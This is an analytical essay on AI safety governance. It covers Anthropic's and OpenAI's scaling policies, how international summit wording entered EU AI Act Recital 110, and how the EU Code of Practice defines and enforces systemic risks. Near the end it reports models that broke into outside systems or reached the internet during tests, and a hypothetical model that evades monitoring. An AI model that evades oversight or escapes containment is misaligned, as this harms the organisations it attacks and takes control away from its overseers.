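Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company had already made smaller changes. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that its next security level had to protect against, and activated that level the same month.

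On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause, giving three main reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

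An argument about competition underlay these reasons. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

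The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it promises to follow them where it is confident that competitors are doing the same. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

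Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that some now considered such commitments worthless, and asked why anyone else should make one if Anthropic could not. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared that without "binary thresholds" danger could rise gradually and never reach a point where anyone has to stop.

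Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it already had competitors when it first made the promise in 2023. It had since become less hopeful that the thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to face the consequences of keeping it. The public may well learn more from the risk reports than from the old policy, but the reports give no reason to expect that Anthropic will pause.

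### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what its strictest threshold meant. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

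On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

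OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

The threshold led OpenAI to slow its work and pay for new safeguards. But the company itself decided when those safeguards were sufficient, and the release came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, saying that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may be true, but when a company rewrites its limits just as its models reach them, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new rules are better or just weaker.

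A threshold also cannot help if the company misjudges which models need monitoring. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

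### Why the frameworks matter for law

Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments already expected laws to follow. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

California's law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the state can enforce them. New York's law will do the same from January 2027. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the voluntary frameworks were a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules.

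A company can keep its voluntary policy separate from the document it writes to comply with the law, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, which includes threats to human existence, while separate compliance documents address California's statutory definition. If California accused Anthropic of failing to follow its framework, the dispute would probably be about the compliance documents, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy might be unenforceable.

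## How the wording entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations that followed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). ChatGPT had come out since the proposal. Late in 2023 the negotiators needed a description of the harm general-purpose models might cause, and governments had just published two, the Hiroshima code on 30 October and the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November.

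The lawmakers acknowledged in Recital 110 of the Act that they had drawn on international work, but they did not name their sources. They listed risks that "international approaches have so far identified".

### The borrowed phrases

The table sets four phrases from the recital beside the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima code of the G7.

| Subject | Earlier text | Recital 110 |
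|---|---|---|
| Control | Bletchley: "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | The same words |
| Weapons | Hiroshima: "including for non-state actors, for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |
| Cyberattack | Hiroshima: "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" |
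| Self-replication | Hiroshima: "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | The same words |

The lawmakers put Bletchley's phrase on misuse and control first, followed by the seven Hiroshima items in their original order. The last item is the risk of a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city. Some of the Hiroshima wording comes from the White House commitments, but the recital also includes the G7's own additions, such as the risk of models training other models.

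The errors in the recital are better evidence that it drew on the G7's list than the similar subjects are, because almost anyone writing such a list would include weapons and hacking. The recital is missing the same comma after "design" that the G7 dropped, so the Act also reads "design acquisition". In the cyber item, the lawmakers rearranged the G7's sentence and dropped the word "which", leaving it ungrammatical.

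Another edit may have changed the meaning, though probably nobody intended it to. The G7 had used "including" to introduce non-state actors. The lawmakers removed the actors but kept "including", which now introduces weapons. Taken literally, the new wording makes weapons only one example of the chemical or nuclear dangers that AI might make easier to cause, and sabotage of a chemical plant could be another.

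An earlier draft was slightly closer to the Hiroshima code. The member states' ambassadors endorsed it on 2 February 2024, when the paragraph was numbered 60m. The draft used the G7's verb in "devote attention" to the risks, which became "pay attention" in the final text. In another sentence, a model's "degree of autonomy" became its "level of autonomy". These look like a language editor's changes. The draft already contained the phrase from Bletchley, so the negotiators almost certainly wrote the paragraph in the three months after that summit.

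The first part of the recital, which comes before the international list, seems to have a European source. It mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Much of this resembles the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which treats illegal content and damage to elections as systemic risks. The recital therefore combines a list written for online platforms with lists written for frontier AI, which would explain why it mentions false information twice.

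### What the lawmakers left out

The lawmakers removed the G7's mention of non-state actors. This did not change the scope of the item on weapons, because the G7 had included such actors only as an example.

The other cuts matter more. Recital 110 omits the G7's caveat that hacking abilities can also help defenders, so a company that wants to keep these abilities will have to justify them itself. The lawmakers also dropped the phrase "as appropriate", which had let developers choose how much attention to give each risk. The G7 had at least addressed the organisations that test models, whereas the recital only reports what others have found.

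The lawmakers narrowed the item on disinformation. The G7 had described the risk as threats to democratic values and human rights, with disinformation as one example. The lawmakers instead named disinformation as the risk, "with threats to democratic values and human rights". Another kind of threat to democracy, such as an AI system that helps a government track its opponents, no longer fits this item easily, although the recital's more general opening could still cover it.

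The EU AI Act does not include the Bletchley Declaration's reference to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The strongest wording it takes from the international texts is the G7's "considerable negative effects".

Recital 110 also lacks the Seoul statement's qualifiers, such as "meaningfully assist" and "without appropriate mitigations", because the statement came too late to be a source for the recital. Parliament approved the Act's text on 13 March 2024, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May, the day before ministers in Seoul adopted their statement. The Act did not enter into force until August, but its text was already final.

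### What a recital can do

In *Nilsson* (C-162/97), the EU Court of Justice held in 1998 that the preamble to an EU law "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on its recitals to depart from the articles. The Court had already explained in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may "cast light on" the meaning of a rule but cannot itself be a rule.

The Commission therefore cannot fine a company for disregarding Recital 110. But if a developer argued that self-replication is too speculative to count as a systemic risk, the Commission could answer that Parliament and the Council had it specifically in mind, and a court would probably give that some weight.

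A recital can guide the reading of an article only where the article leaves room for interpretation. Recital 110 mentions bias "with risks to individuals", but the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks that can spread at scale. An unfair decision about a single job applicant therefore falls outside that definition, despite the recital.

Only the Court of Justice can settle such questions with authority. The European Commission accepts this in its *General FAQ* and acknowledges that its own guidelines are not binding. It will still base its enforcement on them, so its reading of the list will matter most until a developer challenges it in court.

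### The articles that bind

A developer's duties depend on a definition, a classification and a set of obligations, each in a different article.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model. Even harm to public health has to affect the market to qualify, probably because the EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the internal market.

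The word "specific" could become a problem if ordinary models improve enough to pose dangers that once required a frontier model. A developer could then argue that such a danger is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities, even though it has become more widespread.

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Bletchley governments had described frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The wording is close, but no public record shows that the lawmakers copied it. If they did, the phrase had much more effect than anything in Recital 110, because it helps determine which companies have duties.

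According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if technical tests show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

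The Commission bases its own decisions on criteria from an annex to the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, the first criteria are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of computation. Others concern the kinds of input a model accepts, its autonomy and its reach, including whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. None of the criteria refers to a specific danger, so a model could qualify without anyone first assessing whether it can help build a weapon.

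Once a model qualifies, its provider has four further duties under *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

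These duties are binding, but the articles do not list the risks a company must assess or set a level of risk at which it must stop. Recital 110 names self-replication and nuclear weapons among the "systemic risks", but the definition does not. The recital is more important than its legal status suggests because providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance, and the people who write such a code need a list of risks to start from.

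The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lists systemic risks in a binding article. It does not define "systemic risk", as Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty*.

### The 2026 amendments and the compute threshold

In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Among other changes, it postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office new powers. It did not change the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, Articles 51 to 55, or the annex of criteria.

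One of the amendments adds a ban to Article 5, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose, and also those where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Act now has a category, a threshold and a consequence for these images, while its articles on general-purpose models do not mention biological weapons. In a recital, lawmakers wrote that the banned systems "pose a severe risk". The Seoul statement also uses the words "severe risk", but its subject is so different that this is probably a coincidence.

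Article 51 requires the Commission to update the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. Either institution can also revoke this power at any time.

Governments and experts have been asking for the threshold to be updated since at least 2025. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority (LexisNexis (2026), *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI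 Act secondary legislation*). Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, and tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

Raising the figure would spare companies whose models are now far from the frontier. It would also remove the presumption for some models that may be dangerous, since a model does not become safer when stronger ones are released.

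### Is the definition too open?

Carey argues that lawmakers used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their uncertainty about general-purpose models. In finance, where the term has a longer history, it means the danger that one failure will bring down other parts of the system, and economists can study cases such as the 2008 crisis. The AI Act's definition also covers harm from the way a model interacts with society, and most of that harm is still speculative. In Carey's view, the definition of high-impact capabilities adds to the problem because it is circular: it identifies the most advanced models by comparing them with the most advanced models. A company can find the threshold only by looking at existing models.

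The compute threshold is precise, but Carey thinks it does little to identify dangerous models. A model below the threshold could pose a systemic risk if somebody connects it to critical infrastructure, and one above it might pose none.

Carey's most serious objection is that developers can influence what counts as a systemic risk, because they have the technical expertise and carry out the assessments. Carey argues that they are likely to concentrate on dangers they can measure and give less attention to fundamental rights or democratic life. Developers also help write the codes of practice that regulators will use to judge them.

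There is a good case for keeping the definition open, because a fixed scheme can quickly become outdated. The Commission's 2021 proposal did when ChatGPT appeared before lawmakers had finished negotiating. When lawmakers wrote Recital 110, they did not foresee the Seoul ministers' concern with models that deceive the people who supervise them, although the recital's phrase "issues of control" is vague enough to cover it. A closed list in an article would also have let companies argue that they were not responsible for dangers missing from it.

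Carey gives an example from fishing that also supports this case. The EU once set precise rules for the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would recover. The science behind the rules later changed, and experts questioned whether it was wise to catch the large fish instead, because that removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring.

Still, lawmakers could have written an open list into Article 3, stating that systemic risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while leaving room for others. This would have given developers a binding minimum. Or they could have put the list in an annex and let the Commission amend it, as they did for high-risk uses of AI. Carey's criticism is therefore strongest for risks such as biological weapons, where international agreement on the danger was already fairly broad, and weaker for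 risks that nobody understood well in 2023.

Carey also objects that the duties fall on whoever provides the model, although the harm often occurs in products that other companies build with it. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's frontier model does not have to carry out the Article 55 assessment. Article 55 partly fills this gap, because the model's provider has to consider risks from the model's use as well as its development.

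### The example model under the Act

The example model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. This presumption does not depend on its developer's $600 million in revenue or on the worrying test results.

The company must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has done so, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It can argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", but it would be unlikely to succeed with these test results.

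Help with a biological weapon threatens public health and public security, which are both in the Act's definition, and Recital 110 leaves little doubt that such help is covered. The company gains little by disputing whether the help is "meaningful", because the Act does not use that word. It could argue that weaker models give novices the same help, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, but it would need evidence.

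The model's skill at finding software flaws is easier to classify under the Act than under the research proposals that separate finding a flaw from completing a break-in. Recital 110 mentions "vulnerability discovery", so the company should assess this skill even though nobody has shown that the model can carry out a whole attack. The company can raise the benefits for defenders when it decides how to mitigate the risk.

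The model's occasional evasion of monitoring matches the phrase "unintended issues of control". To treat it as a systemic risk, the Commission would also have to show that the evasion could foreseeably cause large-scale harm, which is harder when it has happened only in tests. The company probably does not have to report the evasion as a serious incident, because Article 3 requires a serious incident to lead to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

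The company must therefore evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and secure it. Article 55 sets no limit, in numbers or words, on how much risk may remain, so it does not settle whether the company may then release the model. The company would make that judgment first, and the Commission could then dispute it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. If the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

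A company might still have these duties if it only uses the model internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which seems to exempt a model that only the company's researchers use. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they have never released it publicly.

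## How the EU Code of Practice turned the categories into duties

The AI Act obliges providers of frontier AI models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but its articles do not list those risks or explain how to assess them. Lawmakers left this to a code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office helps companies, researchers and civil society draw up the code, which must cover the types and sources of systemic risk and the measures for managing them. The drafters must also take international approaches into account, so the summit texts could enter EU law through the code as well as through Recital 110.

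According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, led work on the safety and security chapter. Bengio had said a year earlier that regulation would have to accompany the companies' Seoul commitments. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in it (EPRS, 2025). The transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

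### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

Article 55 allows a provider to rely on a code to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard exists. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with whatever the standard covers. The Code offers weaker protection. Its drafters warned that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, a reading copy that one of the vice-chairs put online).

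Companies have the same duties under Article 55 whether or not they sign the Code, but a company that refuses must persuade the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. For companies that sign, the Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, which should reduce paperwork and make the process more predictable. A company may sign only some of the chapters, but the Commission warns that it then loses these benefits for the chapters it leaves out.

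To fine a signatory, the Commission has to show that the company failed in a duty under the Act, not merely that it broke a commitment in the Code. A broken commitment would still be useful evidence, since the company had accepted that measure as a way to comply. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Article 56, as adopted in 2024, also let the Commission approve a code more formally, through an implementing act. This is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers granted by the legislature, and it would have given the code "general validity" across the EU. Even this would probably not have made the Code mandatory, because Article 55 allows other means of compliance. Instead of using this option, the Commission assessed the Code with the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and describes the result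 as confirmation that the Code is "an adequate voluntary tool".

### From six risks to four

The experts proposed six types of systemic risk in their first draft of November 2024: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, a month later, still included discrimination. By the third, in March 2025, only four risks were left.

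The final text still covers automated AI research, as part of loss of control, which may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". This gives a reason to worry about models that train other models, which is that people might be unable to stay in charge. The G7 governments had not given a reason.

Discrimination moved to a second list, of risks that companies might consider, alongside other threats to fundamental rights. This is probably mostly because the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the statement they published with the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs called this requirement "the core component" of the definition. A cheap, old model can discriminate against job applicants as much as a new one, perhaps more, but few such models can help someone design a pathogen.

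In the final text, the experts partly reversed the change. Signatories must now work through five types of risk, one for each interest named in the Act's definition, including fundamental rights. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". They then assess whether each risk meets the rest of the definition. They may decide that none does, but they cannot exclude the four risks on the core list.

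### The four specified risks

The Code of Practice calls these four the "specified systemic risks". Every signatory with a model in this class must treat them as systemic risks, whatever early tests of the model show.

| Specified risk | Definition | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon or material to using it |
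| Loss of control | People losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Sources such as misalignment, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changed goals and power-seeking |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Significantly lowering barriers or increasing impact, for example by automating the discovery of software flaws |
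| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Significantly better persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially over a long exchange or where people cannot detect it |

The CBRN entry is broader than the severe risk that ministers described in Seoul. It covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which they left out, and accidents as well as attacks. It does not limit "malicious actors" to non-state actors, so help for a government's secret programme could count. The Code also replaces the ministers' "meaningfully assist" with "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". Under the Code's glossary, "including" and "includes" introduce the minimum that a term covers, so the entry certainly covers significant help and might cover lesser help, although the new wording sounds stricter.

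The ministers described loss of control as a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight. The Code defines it by what happens to people, and treats the model's behaviour as one of the sources. A model that nobody can reliably shut down because too many services depend on it might therefore fit the Code's opening sentence, even if it has not evaded anyone. However, all the sources listed after that sentence concern the model's own behaviour or abilities.

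Other parts of the Code resemble the Seoul ministers' statement more closely. Its list of risk sources includes "capabilities to evade human oversight" and, like the statement, separates capabilities from propensities. The ministers left open whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. The Code settles this by requiring signatories to report both results to the AI Office.

The similarities in wording and structure don't prove that the drafters worked from the Seoul texts. The drafters wrote that they had taken "international approaches" into account, citing Article 56 and Recital 110, but the final Code mentions neither the Seoul Ministerial Statement nor the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The weapons entry more closely resembles other texts, since its phrase "barriers to entry" goes back through Recital 110 and the Hiroshima code to the White House commitments of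 2023. "Misalignment with human intent" resembles wording in the Bletchley Declaration.

The companies' commitments may have influenced the Code more than the ministers' statement did. The Code follows the same sequence as the commitments, from a framework to thresholds to a decision whether to proceed. Companies may also have borrowed from the Code. Google DeepMind's wording on harmful manipulation and on operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down a model is very close to the Code's. It dates from two months after the Code, which Google had already signed.

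### From identifying a risk to reporting it

A signatory begins with a safety framework. It must confirm the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the criteria for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It then identifies the four specified risks and any others it finds in its own review, and writes scenarios for how each might cause harm.

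The analysis that follows is the most demanding part. The company gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, then tests the model, builds a risk model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Its testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as the relevant attackers could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

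The estimate can be in words rather than numbers, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. This seems sensible given how poor the data on AI-assisted biological attacks are, but it leaves the AI Office with little to check, because one company could rate a risk "moderate" that another would rate "high".

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must define tiers based on the model's capabilities, and it may also include propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must exceed the model's current capabilities. The company also explains which safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had recommended a similar approach, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the chapter.

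Signatories must add a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, for later improvements to the model and for safeguards that fail. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code's procedure does not fix how much risk is too much. The company draws the tiers, chooses the margin and makes the decision, much as it would under the Seoul commitments, but it must justify these choices to an authority that can disagree. The framework also has to be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so a company with unusually lax tiers would have to explain why its rivals' stricter ones were unnecessary. How demanding that comparison is depends on the rivals' frameworks,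 and the low grades that Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave the earlier frameworks suggest that it may not be very demanding.

The company must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, though it can submit an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The report gives the company's reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months. It does not need the AI Office's approval before release.

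The Code requires less public disclosure than the companies promised in Seoul, where they said they would publish their frameworks. Signatories must publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

After release, the deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
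- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The deadline for reporting a cyber breach is shorter than for a death, presumably because an intruder may still be moving through other people's networks while the company investigates. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each of the remaining measures.

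### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included five of the seven companies from the 2023 White House announcement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection and the large Chinese developers were not on it. Meta had publicly refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

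xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It supported that part but described the copyright provisions as overreach and other parts as harmful to innovation. For the risks in the international statements, xAI was therefore as committed as any full signatory. It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

Mistral and IBM signed the full Code. Neither had published a complete safety framework under the Seoul commitments, but the Code required one from any signatory that had a model with systemic risk. They also had more reason to comply than they had under the Seoul commitments, because an authority would soon be able to request the framework.

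Anthropic has withdrawn its unilateral promise to pause development, but under the Code it has still agreed not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, with no exception for what competitors do. The company could probably reconcile the two positions by choosing its acceptance criteria carefully, though it would then have to defend those criteria to the AI Office.

### Objections from industry and rights groups

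Companies mostly complained about cost, uncertainty and how much the rules covered. A week before the final Code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral's chief executive was among them, and Mistral signed the Code within weeks. Google also signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the spread of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

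The chairs' main answer was that very few companies would have to follow the safety chapter. In the statement that Zacherl reproduces, they wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would fall under it. They urged the Commission to keep the number that low by raising the compute threshold or giving companies a quick way to contest their classification, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission has not yet changed the threshold, so the chapter could apply to far more companies than the chairs assumed, though smaller companies are allowed to shorten their reports.

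Rights groups and several members of the European Parliament raised the opposite objection. In a March 2025 letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, members who had helped negotiate the Act said that the third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did.

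The chairs did not directly answer the point about rights in their closing statement, but wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The review of five types of risk in the final text was a real concession, but it does not fully meet the objection, because a company that decides discrimination by its model is not systemic can end its review there. Carey's worry that developers will concentrate on dangers they can measure also has some force here. However, the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, where much of this harm would occur.

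The chairs agreed with critics who thought the Commission was unprepared. They asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, better pay for technical experts, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. They also wanted a review of the safety chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

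The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The procedural rules followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they cover how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine.

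The office has few people for this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and, as the chairs had asked, for whistleblowers.

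The Commission soon had specific incidents to ask about. OpenAI had disclosed the breach of Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had reported that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). By then, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had told developers to "get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

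On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about what the European Commission calls "incidents of loss of control of models". Loss of control is one of the Code's four specified risks, and the Commission was using the term for events that had happened. That month the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

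*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies. No public record shows a fine or a recall under these rules so far.

The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this as the main uncertainty in the case. The Commission could answer that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally refers to a planned trial, and these companies had planned to keep their models contained. People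 familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Code partly helps the Commission here. Both companies have agreed to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release, and to use sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of them. They would therefore find it awkward to argue that the Commission has no authority over what happens inside the laboratory. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of an EU regulation, and if a court decides that testing falls outside the Act, these promises become unenforceable. OpenAI could also point out that it disclosed its breach before the Commission's powers began.

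A harmonised standard would eventually replace the Code as the safest way to show compliance, but none seems to exist yet for frontier models. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, and that work fell behind schedule. As Lawfare explains, the Digital Omnibus proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to whether standards were ready. For now, companies can show compliance only by following the Code or by using a method of their own.

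### The example model under the Code

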